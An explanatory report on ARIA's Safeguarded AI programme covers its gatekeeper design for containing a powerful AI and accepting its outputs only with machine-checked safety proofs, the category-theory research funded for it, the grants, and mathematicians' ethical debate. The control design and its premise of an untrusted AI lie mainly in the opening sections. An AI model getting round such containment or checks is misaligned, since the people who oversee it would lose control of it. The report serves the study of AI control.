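# Category theorists and formal-methods researchers in ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

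## What Safeguarded AI set out to build

Safeguarded AI is a research programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body in the United Kingdom that funds speculative research. It originally aimed to use powerful AI in settings such as electricity grids and clinical trials, with a mathematical guarantee of safety. ARIA first funded 22 teams of mathematicians and computer scientists. Most came from category theory (a branch of mathematics about how structures combine and translate into one another), logic, or formal methods (the practice of proving that software and hardware behave as they should). Their job was to design a language for describing how some part of the world behaves, specifying what must not happen there, and proving that it will not, all in a form that a computer can check.

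According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme has a budget of £59 million. Work began in mid-2024 and should finish at the end of 2027. ARIA hires programme directors, who each pick a neglected area of research, publish a vision for it and award grants. The founding director of Safeguarded AI was David Dalrymple, a software engineer known as "davidad" who had co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin. He is now an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before it began, now directs it.

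Dalrymple set out the plan in a "programme thesis" in February 2024 and revised it later that year. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, starts from a complaint about how developers test AI. In an evaluation, they put a finite set of questions to a model and estimate how often the answers are unsafe. In red-teaming, skilled people try to provoke the worst answers they can. Both methods can uncover a fault, but a clean result is weak evidence, because users will later try prompts that no tester thought of, or build the model into larger programs that behave differently from the model alone. What Dalrymple wanted was a statement about every starting condition C in some infinite family I of plausible ones:

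for every C in I: P(the system behaves unsafely, starting from C) ≤ p

No finite amount of questioning establishes a claim about "every C". A proof can.

In the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *David Dalrymple on Safeguarded, Transformative AI*, he said the programme was for a period when an AI might be too dangerous to connect to the internet, or even to let talk freely with people, but could still be contained. This period would fall between present-day systems, whose main risk he thought was misuse, and later systems so capable that trying to contain them would be hubris. His median guess was that the period would last six or seven years. During it, he wanted to use the contained AI only to design narrow, special-purpose controllers that come with safety guarantees.

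### The gatekeeper workflow, on a water tank

The 2024 plan centred on the gatekeeper, a system that allows an AI's output to be used only if it comes with a valid proof of safety.

In this example, a water tank's level is a whole number from 0 to 10, and the tank overflows at 10. Every minute the level rises or falls by one. It rises with probability 2/3 when the pump is off and 1/3 when the pump is on. A run starts at level 3 and ends when the tank is empty or overflows. A controller is a rule for switching the pump on or off each minute based on the level.

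People and AI begin by writing two documents together. One is the world model, a formal description of how the relevant part of the world may behave. For the tank, it consists of the rules just given. In the thesis, AI assistants draft parts of the model from scientific papers, data and conversations with experts, and people review each change much as software companies review code. Human audit matters more here than at any other step, because the model is a premise of every later proof. On the podcast, Dalrymple added that the assistants should have roughly present-day ability, well below the level that would make them dangerous.

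The other document is the specification, a formal statement of which behaviours are acceptable. For the tank:

P(the level reaches 10 before it reaches 0, starting from 3) ≤ 1/100

This requirement is about the water itself, whereas a rule about the controller's inputs and outputs alone would cover only readings and switches. Dalrymple's own example is more ambitious. It requires the probability that someone comes to harm who would have escaped it had the AI done nothing to stay below 1 in 10,000. It is easy to write the wrong requirement. For example, a pump that never stops will satisfy the tank's specification and leave the town without water. Dalrymple's remedy was to have a language model search for outcomes that meet the current specification but that people would hate, and show them to the specification's writers, who then amend it.

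Next comes the powerful AI. It sits inside hardware and an operating system that limit what can pass in or out, and it receives a fully defined problem: find a controller, and a proof certificate for it. A proof certificate is a mathematical object, cheap to check, which shows that the controller meets the specification in the given world model. Say the AI proposes to keep the pump on at every level, and hands over these eleven numbers:

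| Level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 1/1024 | 1/512 | 1/256 | 1/128 | 1/64 | 1/32 | 1/16 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |

Each number is a claimed ceiling on the chance of an overflow from that level. The checker, a small program that people wrote and trust, confirms that no number is negative and that the number at level 10 is at least 1. At each level from 1 to 9, it confirms that the number is no smaller than the average of its two neighbours, weighted by the chance of moving to each. At level 9, for instance, 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/2, which passes. Last, it compares the number at level 3, which is 1/128, with the limit of 1/100. The number is below the limit, so the controller goes into use. The test works because a quantity that starts at 1/128 and never rises on average cannot end at 1 in more than one run out of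 128.

Now suppose the AI tries to save electricity with a controller that leaves the pump off below level 5. In this model that controller floods the floor in about 30 per cent of runs, so no list of numbers can pass as its certificate, and the checker rejects it. The checker would also reject a good controller with a faulty certificate, so a rejection doesn't prove that a controller is dangerous. An acceptance does not depend on the AI's honesty or competence. This appealed to Dalrymple, who wanted to hand the search for proofs to systems that nobody understands or trusts. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper by 17 researchers on this family of methods, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) compare the search to finding a needle in a haystack. Checking a proof once it has been found is much easier, and they think a few hundred lines of human-written code can do it.

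Dalrymple did not expect to prove everything about real systems in advance, since there are far too many possible situations. On the podcast he described combining a large neural network that does the work, a small backup controller that only keeps things safe, and a check at every time step. If the network's next action carries too high a risk of reaching a state from which the backup could not recover, the backup takes over. In the tank, the network might pump less, with the always-on rule as the backup. The advance proof covers the whole combination and uses induction to show that if the system is in a recoverable state now, it will very probably be in one a step later.

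In a revised edition of the thesis, Dalrymple loosened the standard of proof somewhat by also accepting risk estimates that are certain to be correct only in the limit of unlimited computation. He did so because he was unsure that AI could find full proofs for systems of practical size.

### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee covers the controller that the powerful AI produces, not the AI itself, and it holds relative to the world model.

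In the thesis, the network that goes into use may start as a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, which engineers then fine-tune, prune or distil until a proof about it becomes feasible. The proof covers only the finished network in its one task, not the original frontier model. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the position paper, explained this choice in a comment under Ammann's *In response to critiques of guaranteed safe AI*. He thought direct proofs about transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, were unlikely to be practical. So the plan does not restrict how the model computes its answer, but the answer must come with a proof that a gatekeeper can check.

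The guarantee also holds only relative to the model. If a storm raises the true chance of the tank's level rising to 1/2 even with the pump on, three runs in ten overflow. The certificate's proof about the model is still correct, but the model no longer describes the tank accurately. Ammann's answer is to make the model less specific. A model that gives the chance of rising as "at most 1/3" covers many more tanks than one that gives it as exactly 1/3, and the eleven numbers above pass for all of them, though it still doesn't cover the storm. The main dispute about the plan is whether anyone can write models that are both true and useful in the settings where frontier AI operates.

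### The ideas the mathematicians brought

Formal verification means proving that a system meets a specification, given stated assumptions. The checker's arithmetic is verification because it covers every possible run of the tank, whereas simulating the tank a thousand times would be testing. Engineers have verified serious software. In *Safeguarded AI*, her May 2026 rewrite of the thesis, Ammann points to seL4, a verified microkernel (the innermost part of an operating system) that withstood sustained attack by expert testers on real machines, including a manned helicopter. She adds that proof effort has historically scaled badly with system size.

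People usually write such proofs in a proof assistant, a program that accepts definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language and checks every step. For example, to show that the sum of two even numbers is even, the user writes the numbers as 2k and 2m and supplies the step 2k + 2m = 2(k + m). The program confirms that the step follows from the rules of arithmetic. Only a small core of the software, the kernel, has to be correct for the result to be trustworthy.

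A category consists of objects and arrows between them. An arrow f from A to B and an arrow g from B to C compose into an arrow g∘f from A to C. The only other requirements are that composition does not depend on grouping, so h∘(g∘f) = (h∘g)∘f, and that every object has an arrow to itself that does nothing. In the tank example, the objects are the water level, a signal that is either "high" or "low", and the pump setting. A float switch is an arrow from level to signal, and a relay is an arrow from signal to pump setting. Wiring the switch to the relay composes them into an arrow from level to pump setting.

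A functor is a translation from one category to another that preserves composition: F(g∘f) = F(g)∘F(f). One such functor translates each device into a table of probabilities. Suppose the switch signals "high" with probability 0.9 when the tank is nearly full, and the relay starts the pump with probability 0.95 on a "high" signal and never on a "low" one. Multiplying the tables gives a probability of 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 that the pump starts when the tank is nearly full. Because the translation is a functor, an engineer gets the same answer by wiring the devices together and then translating the whole, or by translating each device and then multiplying the tables.

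String diagrams are drawings of this algebra, with a box for each arrow and a wire for each object. The switch and relay become two boxes on one line. The drawing is a formal expression, and certain ways of rearranging it are valid steps in a calculation. If a second tank has its own switch on a parallel wire, the two switches can slide past each other, because their left-to-right order makes no difference.

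Compositional reasoning derives facts about a whole system from facts about its parts and their connections. Suppose one tank drains into another. One team proves that the upper tank never releases more than one unit of water a minute, and another proves that the lower tank never overflows if it receives no more than that. Together, the proofs show that the lower tank never overflows, without anyone having to check the combined states of both tanks. If each tank has 11 possible states, two tanks have only 121 combined states, but ten have about 26 billion. This growth is why a programme that aimed to work on power grids emphasised composition so heavily.

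### Why no existing language would do

Scientists already have many formal languages for describing systems, and each suits some systems better than others. A differential equation describes a quantity that changes continuously. For example, the depth of water h in a tank with floor area A obeys dh/dt = (inflow − outflow)/A. A Markov process, such as the whole-number tank, jumps between states with probabilities that depend only on the present state. A Petri net moves tokens between places according to rules, which suits queues and shared resources, such as a single repair crew that serves two pumps.

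A real waterworks combines continuous depths, random rain, pumps that are either on or off, and a crew that cannot be in two places at once. Ammann argues that choosing any one of the existing modelling languages would have limited the range of applications from the start. Models from different fields also have to connect to one another. Dalrymple's example was a lockdown, which belongs in an epidemic model but changes the demand in a power grid model.

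Dalrymple asked for what he called a meta-ontology, a framework in which people and AI can define whatever kinds of things they need. He did not want mathematicians to build one enormous language by hand, with an entry for every kind of thing in the world. Early AI researchers had tried that, and he accepted the computer scientist Richard Sutton's argument that the world's complexity is endless. The theory of differential equations is a modest example of such a framework, since anyone can use it to describe a tank even though it has no built-in concept of one. Dalrymple listed languages that the new framework should incorporate, from differential equations and Petri nets to the types of model behind chatbots and image generators. The framework also had to handle infinite state spaces and distinguish chance from ignorance. The programme bet that category theory could provide a shared basis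 for these languages, because Petri nets, circuits and string diagrams are all, to a category theorist, collections of objects related under rules.

### The technical areas

ARIA divided the work into technical areas (TAs). It cancelled the machine-learning area in the change of plan that began in late 2025. In May 2026 Ammann renumbered the remaining areas, so "TA2" means machine learning in older documents and applications in recent ones.

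| Area in 2024 | Its task | Area since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TA1 Scaffolding | Show that people can specify safety in the real world formally, and give them the tools | TA1 Tooling |
| TA1.1 Theory | Design the mathematical languages for models, specifications and certificates | TA1.1 Theory |
| TA1.2 Backend | Build the software that stores models and checks certificates | TA1.2 Infrastructure |
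| TA1.3 Human-computer interface | Let people write, question and audit the models | TA1.3 Interaction Paradigms |
| TA1.4 Sociotechnical integration | Work out how affected groups should agree on acceptable risk | TA1.4 Socio-Technical Integration |
| TA2 Machine Learning | Train controllers that carry proven bounds and still beat uncertified ones | None |
| TA3 Applications | Get an organisation to use such a controller in real operations | TA2 Applications |

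The 22 mathematical projects belonged to TA1.1, the theory strand. Dalrymple also wanted at least one working demonstration in a field where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. Balancing the electricity grid was one candidate. On the podcast he said this cost about £3 billion a year, up from perhaps half a billion a decade earlier. He added that grid operators reasonably refuse to trust ordinary AI with the task.

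Dalrymple's largest hope was to make rival powers willing to hold back from unrestricted AI. The thesis contains a simple game in which two powers each choose between unrestricted AI and AI that works only inside guaranteed systems. If restraint must last for decades and yields almost nothing, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Dalrymple calculated that if restraint needs to last less than about 15 years and meanwhile yields more than about 5 per cent of what unrestricted AI would, each side does best by holding back as long as the other does too. A convincing demonstration was supposed to persuade governments and companies that both conditions could be met.

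## Who was invited, who was funded and who stayed out

On 11 April 2024 ARIA invited researchers to apply for the theory strand. It offered up to £3.5 million for the first year and expected to make 10 to 16 awards, but made 22. Dalrymple explained in the call for proposals that the theory came first because most of the programme depended on progress in it.

According to the call, the finished languages should cover about two dozen kinds of model, several ways of connecting them, and at least two kinds of proof certificate. No applicant had to meet all these requirements, or even recognise every term in them. Dalrymple thought that mathematical modelling had split into groups that did not know one another's concepts, and he wanted the programme to bring those groups together. Applicants therefore did not need a plan for the whole theory strand. They needed just one problem that was "plausibly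 critical" to it, meaning that the best plan, whatever it turned out to be, might well require a solution to that problem.

Applicants had to state their problem precisely, with several success criteria formal enough to write in a proof assistant. When applicants asked what this meant, Dalrymple told them to state the theorems that would be the main result of a paper if the project succeeded. For example, someone working on certificates for the water tank might have promised to prove that whenever a controller's true risk of overflow is at most 1/100, there is a list of numbers that the checker will accept as proof. Applicants also had to compare two or three approaches. Ideally, Dalrymple wanted them to take three variations on a new idea, show why one was worse, and leave the other two open with specific questions to investigate.

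Six of the eleven themes that the call welcomed come from category theory, among them string diagrams and "categorical systems theory". Dalrymple added that the list was meant to encourage people who worked on those themes and should not discourage anyone else. He was unlikely to fund approaches that fitted badly with probability or causal reasoning, and he did not yet want software, except small programs that tested an idea.

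### The terms

ARIA was willing to pay for more than 80 per cent of a senior academic's time, and it was keen to have early-career researchers lead projects. Dalrymple described both as untypical of academic research. Universities, companies, charities and individuals could all apply. Applicants from abroad had to show how their work would benefit the UK, but those who would set up in the UK and do most of the research there counted as UK applicants.

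Dalrymple discouraged joint proposals from several institutions, especially if the people were unlikely to work together about once a week. ARIA was flexible about this, since at least five funded projects had members in more than one place.

The teams had to make everything they produced open. Papers and other texts carry a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone reuse them with credit. Users can choose to take the software under either the MIT or the Apache 2 licence, both of which allow almost any use, including in closed-source commercial products. Anyone who patented a result had to promise not to use the patent against others.

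The teams also had to meet every quarter and look for ways to make their mathematics fit together. They could change direction if a problem turned out to be intractable or badly posed, provided they discussed it with Dalrymple first. At least one project changed its title. Alex Kavvos of the University of Bristol began with "Two-dimensional Kripke Semantics and World Models", and ARIA now lists his project as "Event Structures as World Models".

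Under one unusual term, the teams assessed one another in a confidential survey twice a year. ARIA wanted to know whether each team used other teams' results and they used its results, how its peers rated it as a collaborator, and whether anyone outside the programme was excited about its work. Dalrymple wrote that these measures were meant to approximate each team's Shapley value.

The Shapley value comes from game theory and divides the worth of a joint result among the people who produced it. Imagine that the teams join a project one at a time, and credit each with the worth it adds on arrival. Because this depends on the order in which they arrive, take the average over every possible order. If v(S) is the worth of what a group of teams S could achieve without the others, and there are n teams, then the Shapley value of team i is:

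φᵢ = (1/n!) × the sum, over all n! orders, of [v(teams before i, together with i) − v(teams before i)]

Suppose that certified control of the water tank is worth 12 and requires a language for models and a format for certificates. Team A supplies the language. Teams B and C each supply a format, and either format is enough. A adds 12 whenever it joins after B or C, which happens in four of the six possible joining orders, so its Shapley value is 8. B adds 12 only in the order A, B, C, so its value is 2, and C's is also 2.

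Dalrymple had *expected* worth in mind. If each format has an independent one-in-two chance of working, the three teams together are worth 9 on average, and their values become 5, 2 and 2. The total is smaller, but the rivals B and C get a larger share of it because each would still be useful if the other failed. This suited a programme that wanted several approaches to the same problem.

Nobody could do this calculation for the real programme, because 22 teams can form about four million possible groups and someone would have to put a value on each. Asking colleagues is a reasonable substitute, but it probably favours work that others can use straight away, such as a handy notation, over a theorem that will matter in five years.

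### The 22 projects

The table is based on Dalrymple's list of the funded teams. The classification by field is this report's, not ARIA's, and several projects could fit under more than one heading.

| Lead | Institution | Main mathematical tool | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Category theory** | | | |
| Fabio Zanasi | University College London | String diagrams | Find complete rules for calculating with diagrams of random processes |
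| David Corfield | Independent | Applied category theory, with modal logic (the logic of necessity and possibility) | Develop concepts that other teams can use |
| David Jaz Myers | Topos Research UK | Double categories (categories with two kinds of arrow) | Help experts and software build an auditable model of the setting in which an AI will work |
| Filippo Bonchi | University of Pisa | Coalgebra (the mathematics of observable behaviour) | Bound how much two systems can differ in behaviour |
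| Matteo Capucci | Independent | Double categories | Classify the logics that people use to reason about systems, and connect them |
| Jade Master, Zans Mihejevs | Glasgow Lab for AI Verification | Type theory (rules for which expressions make sense) | Let programmers write categorical concepts directly as code |
| Sam Staton | University of Oxford | Categorical probability | Model chance and ignorance, and keep track of changes to models |
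| Amar Hadzihasanovic | Tallinn University of Technology | Petri nets with several modes | Describe systems that switch between modes of operation |
| Pawel Sobocinski | Tallinn University of Technology | String diagrams joined to first-order logic | Design graphical languages for specifications that involve chance |
| Nicola Gambino | University of Manchester | Profunctors (a counterpart, for categories, of relations between sets) | Provide one concept for studying many formal theories |
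| **Logic and programming languages** | | | |
| Ohad Kammar | University of Edinburgh | Quasi-Borel spaces (a setting for probability that also covers random functions) | Design a core language into which others can translate |
| Ekaterina Komendantskaya, Robert Atkey | Southampton and Heriot-Watt; Strathclyde | Quantitative predicate logic (statements have degrees of truth) | Connect requirements on a neural network to requirements on the machine it runs |
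| Nobuko Yoshida | University of Oxford | Probabilistic session types (types that describe an exchange of messages) | Make sure that communicating components follow a protocol |
| Alexandra Silva | University College London and Cornell | Outcome Logic (a logic for both correct and faulty results of programs) | Reason about programs that use randomness and run side by side |
| Alex Kavvos | University of Bristol | Two-dimensional Kripke semantics (models of changing states, with evidence for each change) | Develop logics whose proofs can serve as certificates |
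| Vineet Rajani, Dominic Orchard | University of Kent | Graded modal types (types that also track quantities such as cost) | Check limits on the cost of machine-learning programs automatically |
| **Formal verification** | | | |
| Alessandro Abate | University of Oxford | Certificates that neural networks help to find | Certify AI agents against more than one model and specification |
| Radu Calinescu | University of York | Stochastic models, with inference from data | Build one framework for modelling and verifying uncertain systems |
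| Mirco Giacobbe | University of Birmingham | Supermartingales (quantities that never rise on average) | Certify requirements about the order and timing of events |
| Stefano Gogioso | Hashberg Ltd | Tensor networks (linked arrays of numbers) | Analyse systems that combine chance, software and neural networks |
| **Other fields** | | | |
| Vanessa Kosoy | Association of Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER) | Learning theory | Prove guarantees for AI that learns, up to and beyond human level |
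| Fernando Rosas | University of Sussex | Computational mechanics (the study of what a process must remember for its future to be predictable) | Find the level of detail at which a model is both accurate and cheap |

By this count, ten projects are in category theory, six in logic and programming languages, four in formal verification and two in other fields. Kammar's and Silva's projects also use categorical tools, so at least 12 of the 22 clearly use category theory. The teams also overlapped. Abate, Giacobbe and Capucci each led one project and belonged to the team of another, and Owen Lynch worked on both Myers's and Staton's.

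ARIA does not seem to have published how many people applied or from which fields, so the public knows only about the funded teams. Category theorists may have submitted most of the proposals or been selected at an unusually high rate. A call in which six of the eleven themes were categorical could have had either effect.

The call also sought people who make teaching materials, such as videos, to explain the harder mathematics to engineers. None of the 22 projects is mainly about making such materials.

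### Who received how much

ARIA publishes its larger grants by recipient, not by project, so matching them to the table takes some inference. The University of Oxford's *ARIA-funded research projects set to facilitate advancements in AI* also reports the Oxford awards, giving £682,000 for Staton, £234,000 for Abate and £85,000 for Yoshida. ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2024) gives slightly higher figures for Abate (£243,317) and Yoshida (£89,484). Staton's grant runs for two years and nearly all the others for one.

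The largest sum probably went to Myers's project. ARIA granted £475,116 to the British branch of the Topos Institute and £304,866 to its American parent, about £780,000 in total. Birmingham received £596,349, which may cover Gogioso's project as well as Giacobbe's, since Giacobbe is on both teams and the list shows no separate grant to Hashberg. An award of £345,117 to an organisation called Ashgro was probably for Kosoy's team at ALTER.

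The smallest grants went to Pisa, which received £64,560, and two individuals whose names ARIA removed, who received £51,560 and £67,750. The two individuals must be Corfield and Capucci, the only independent leads, but the list doesn't show who received which grant. The median project received about £230,000.

The awards come to about £5.5 million, including a second grant to University College London, of £259,273, listed in the next quarter's edition of ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2024). An Oxford grant that appears twice in the list is counted once. With only half of Staton's two-year grant included, the total is about £5.2 million, still roughly 50% more than the call had offered for the first year.

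### What the money did to the field

Applied category theory is a small field, and the programme drew in much of it. John Baez, an American mathematician who helped build the field, wrote in *Category Theorists in AI* (2025) that applied category theorists were "flocking to AI, because that's where the money is".

The Topos Institute in Berkeley, California, specialises in category theory. Three young researchers there, Sophie Libkind, David Jaz Myers and Owen Lynch, wrote the proposal for one of the 22 projects. When ARIA accepted it, they moved to Britain and joined others at a new branch, Topos UK, which Baez later described as largely funded by ARIA. The rule that treated applicants as British if they moved their work to Britain was made for cases like this.

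The Glasgow Lab for AI Verification, or GLAIVE, is a non-profit company that designs programming languages based on category theory. The people working for it included Master, Mihejevs and two established category theorists, Neil Ghani and Jules Hedges. ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2024–25* (2025) lists "a new AI research startup in Glasgow" among the agency's early achievements. It does not name the startup, but GLAIVE is the obvious candidate.

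These jobs were less secure than one might expect from the sums. Most grants lasted 12 months. ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2025) lists two payments to GLAIVE, in February and March 2025, of about £29,000 each, each close to a twelfth of its award. ARIA had said in the call that a second year would have about £1.9 million, roughly a third of what it had committed to the first round, and that existing teams would have to apply again and newcomers could compete with them. Anyone who had moved country or founded a company for the programme was therefore taking a considerable risk.

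Working in industry could be even riskier. Baez tells the story of Symbolica, which raised $30 million after researchers published a paper on category theory and neural networks. Its founder hired several category theorists, fell out with them over the direction of the research, and fired some.

ARIA funded a wide range of people, including Corfield, a philosopher of mathematics. His project was to use category theory where philosophers usually rely on older kinds of logic. One of his aims was to work out how the three modes of inference distinguished by the American philosopher Charles Peirce are related. Deduction draws out the consequences of a rule, induction generalises from cases, and abduction proposes an explanation, as when someone finds water on the floor and guesses that the pump has failed. The link to safety is loose, though people who write world models use all three. The grant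 was also small, at no more than £67,750. Individuals received about 2 per cent of the money in the theory strand, compared with 0.4 per cent across everything ARIA funded that year.

Under Baez's post, the mathematician Tom Leinster asked Corfield what ARIA was like to work with. Leinster disliked its management jargon and suspected links to the military and intelligence world, because he had read that ARIA was meant to be a British version of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Corfield answered that it had mostly been "great fun" to talk over ideas with so many like-minded people, and that he had seen nothing troubling. He was receiving a grant at the time, so his answer is weak evidence. ARIA says that DARPA inspired it, but its sponsor is the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, not the Ministry of Defence. The resemblance to DARPA is therefore better evidence of how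 ARIA picks and manages projects than of who will use the results.

### The argument over taking part

Category theorists were already arguing about their funding when ARIA was choosing its teams. In *Evil*, Magnus (2024) asked users of an online forum for category theorists whether their subject really risked doing great harm. Baez replied that it was no riskier than other applied mathematics. People who had thought of themselves as pure mathematicians now had to face questions that applied mathematicians had faced for years. The US Defense Department had given large grants to researchers in a neighbouring field, and the Topos Institute had so far relied largely on the US military and a few technology billionaires for funding.

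A year later, Baez (2025) reported in *Safeguarded AI Meeting* that 50 category theorists and software engineers were meeting in Bristol for the programme. He had decided not to join, though the programme was using some of his mathematics. He thought it might make AI better but also have various bad effects. He was watching "with fascination and profoundly mixed emotions".

When a reader asked him to say more, Baez agreed that helping with safeguarded AI was on average safer than helping to make AI more powerful, and he was glad that ARIA was funding the safer work. But mathematicians could also work on other things. Leinster had worked for a time on measures of biodiversity, and Baez was developing mathematics for epidemic models. Baez thought someone in his position could do powerful applied mathematics and nudge it towards good uses, avoid it if the possible harm was too great, or stop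 worrying and let history decide. He rejected the last option as a wilful refusal of responsibility and said he was wavering between the other two. To him, retreating into something harmless, such as the mathematics of music, also felt like shirking.

Matteo Capucci, who led one of the 22 projects, disagreed. He saw the programme as "next-gen control theory", which used machine learning to run critical processes safely and with less waste. His example was balancing an electricity grid, and he thought much of the move to clean energy depended on getting that right. The category theorists were building tools for modelling and verification, mostly from parts that already existed, and what was new was doing everything at once. He accepted that people might misuse the tools, but argued that category theorists work so abstractly that they can't rule out bad uses of anything they do. He thought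 that staying in an ivory tower would waste the privilege and resources society had given them, and that they should present their work in ways that encourage good applications and be politically active.

Baez refused to take part, but the programme could still use his published mathematics. He had developed structured and decorated cospans, which are ways of joining systems along shared boundaries. By his own account, they helped to inspire Myers's double operadic theory of systems (DOTS), the framework that became central to the theory strand. Baez therefore withheld only his labour and his name. His name may matter more than it seems. On the forum in 2024, Cole Comfort argued that mathematicians who accept an organisation's money may make that organisation look more legitimate, whether or not their theorems are ever useful.

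Epidemic research raises the same difficulty. Baez had admitted on the same forum that his group's epidemic software could model many other things and that nothing prevented "truly horrid alternative uses". His answer was to keep the good uses ahead of the bad ones, which is close to what Capucci recommends. They still differ over where a mathematician has any influence. Baez could choose his collaborators and the first applications in epidemiology, whereas ARIA's theorists had less control because ARIA chose the applications through separate competitions.

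Capucci describes the tools fairly, and the water tank is a control problem of this sort, but his description leaves out the programme's larger aims. In the call that Capucci answered, Dalrymple wrote that the most ambitious goal was a combined model of every process critical to humanity's safety from catastrophe. A global network of AI systems would use it to stop all other AI systems, and one another, from taking actions that carried too much catastrophic risk. That goal raises questions about power that a better-run electricity grid does not. Control theory is also not an especially reassuring comparison. Hedges, of GLAIVE, had used it on the forum as his standard example of mathematics with mixed uses, since it can steer both ballistic missiles and planned economies.

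If the work is too abstract for its makers to steer away from harm, as Capucci argues, it is not clear why presenting it well should steer it towards good. He could reply that presentation influences which applications come first and who takes an interest. That is plausible, but it concedes that theorists have some influence, which brings back Baez's question about how to use it. Once the teams have released their software under MIT and Apache licences, they cannot forbid an army or a surveillance company to use it, so most of their influence comes earlier, when they decide what to build and for whom.

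Owen Lynch, of the Topos team, offered Magnus a more hopeful argument. He said that applied category theory mainly helps large groups combine their knowledge, and that it is harder to organise a large group for evil than for good. Kevin Carlson objected that groups can easily unite to harm outsiders, and Capucci himself added that people often do great harm while sincerely believing they are doing good. Lynch accepted this, but thought that societies gradually learn to resist some kinds of evil. The objections seem stronger, because armies are large organisations that have to combine the work of many specialists, and they would benefit from the kind of help Lynch describes.

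Comfort expected most category theory to produce nothing of concrete value for a very long time, and he thought it close to a delusion of grandeur to believe that anyone could predict its impact. If he is right, there is less harm for Baez to answer for and less benefit for Capucci to promise. Hedges said that the risk of people using applied category theory for evil was exactly equal to its potential to be applied at all. Someone who takes ARIA's money because the tools may one day run a power grid cannot also dismiss the dangers by saying that nobody will ever use the tools.

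In a message that Baez reposted, Julian Rohrhuber recalled the 1955 manifesto by Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein, which he thought prepared the way for the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. The cryptographer Phillip Rogaway had called on his own profession to work towards something similar, and Rohrhuber thought the case for category theorists was just as concrete, because AI had become part of a kind of arms race. An agreement across the profession could achieve more than Baez's refusal, because when one person declines a grant, someone else can take it.

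## Building models from parts: category theory as the common language

The case for basing the modelling languages on category theory rests on four premises:

1. Real systems combine parts that different fields model in different ways.
2. People in all these fields build large models from parts that meet at interfaces.
3. Category theory can state the rules for joining parts once, for every field.
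4. A theorem about joining parts then applies in every field that obeys those rules.

Ammann compares the goal to the relational model of databases, which Edgar Codd published in 1970. Codd described data of every kind in one mathematical form, and others built the query language SQL on top of it.

Most engineers would accept the first premise, but they might doubt that it calls for new mathematics. Climate scientists join models of different parts of the Earth without much rigour, and the results are good enough to use. The science writer Natalie Wolchover found in *Can the Most Abstract Math Make the World a Better Place?* that applied category theorists had made no headway in climate science, partly for this reason. The category theorists argue that more rigour would make the models stronger and more flexible. Rigour matters to Safeguarded AI for a more specific reason. A forecaster can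 compare a loosely joined model with tomorrow's weather, but a proof that a tank will not overflow has to follow from the model's definition. That definition must therefore include how the rain model connects to the tank model.

In *Towards a double operadic theory of systems* (2025), Libkind and Myers write that no one quite agrees on what a "system" is and that no one needs to. In their view, a system interacts with its surroundings only through its interface, and people can describe interfaces and the ways of joining them separately from the systems themselves. Connections differ between fields. The wire from a float switch carries a signal one way, whereas water can flow either way through a pipe between two tanks. Libkind and Myers therefore let each field decide what its own connections mean. As a result, their shared structure does not by itself connect a Petri net to a differential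 equation. Somebody still has to write a translation and prove that it preserves the way systems are joined.

Learning the mathematics also takes a lot of time. Amar Hadzihasanovic, who leads one of the funded projects, told Wolchover that when he offers people a better-founded version of their model, they ask how long it will take. "It's a big investment before you can reap the benefits," he said. The subject also moves quickly. Corfield (2025) says in *Safeguarding via category-theoretic systems theory* that *Seven Sketches*, a textbook from 2019, already needs updating because double categories are now everywhere in applied category theory. Ammann expects AI agents to use the new language more than people do, which would shift much of the learning onto machines. But people still have to audit the world model, so they will need to learn the language unless they can work from diagrams or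 from translations they have good reason to trust.

The practical benefits so far are modest. Baez told Wolchover that conventional software treats 35 dollars, 35 people and 35 doses of a drug as the same number, which makes it easier to confuse them. Category theory keeps them apart, but so does any programming language that checks units. StockFlow, which Baez built with the computer scientist Nate Osgood and others to model epidemics, is a stronger example. While working on Canada's response to the pandemic, Osgood had been frustrated that existing programs did not let experts from different fields combine their knowledge. With StockFlow, one specialist can model how a disease spreads, another can model how health inequalities affect infection rates, and they can join the two models.

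Epidemiologists have not yet widely adopted StockFlow, but Osgood teaches it to his students in the hope that the next generation will. Capucci told Wolchover it was "a bit true" that applied category theorists were underdogs whom nobody liked. The effort of starting again would be enough to explain the low adoption, even if the mathematics is sound. But low adoption also means that few outsiders have tested whether these methods save work on a large model. Applied category theorists reasonably predict that the benefits will come as systems grow more complex and AI becomes more involved in them.

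### Interfaces, wirings and maps

DOTS, the double operadic theory of systems, starts from six questions that any theory of systems has to answer.

| Question | Answer for water tanks |
|---|---|
| What is a system? | A tank, with an equation for its level |
| What is its interface? | The level that it shows to its neighbours, and the levels that it reads from them |
| How do interfaces connect? | Through a pipe, so that each tank's equation uses the other's level |
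| What do connected systems form? | One larger system, with both levels and both equations |
| What is a map between systems? | A rule that sends states of one to states of the other and respects how both change |
| When do maps combine along a connection? | When they agree about the levels at the pipe |

Category theorists already had good answers to the first four questions. One answer uses an operad, a collection of operations that each turn several inputs into one output and that plug into one another. Let S(I) be the set of all systems with interface I. A wiring that joins n interfaces inside an outer interface J then gives an operation:

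S(I₁) × … × S(Iₙ) → S(J)

For example, one wiring takes any two tanks with suitable interfaces and returns the waterworks they form. The wiring is separate from the tanks, so an engineer can replace a tank and keep the wiring.

This is enough to build a waterworks but not to describe what it does. For that, Libkind and Myers use maps between systems. For example, a clock can have the whole numbers as its states and move from n to n + 1 at each tick. A map from this clock to a machine assigns a state of the machine to every time, so that each tick matches one step of the machine. The map is a trajectory, one possible history of the machine. Similarly, a map from a system with a single unchanging state gives a steady state of the machine. Other maps simplify a system. Libkind and Myers map an epidemic model in which people recover for good to one in which they can fall ill again, by merging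 "recovered" with "susceptible".

Baez and several colleagues had added maps to the operad approach in 2017, but only between systems with the same interface. Trajectories require maps between systems with different interfaces, because a clock has no input for the level of a neighbouring tank.

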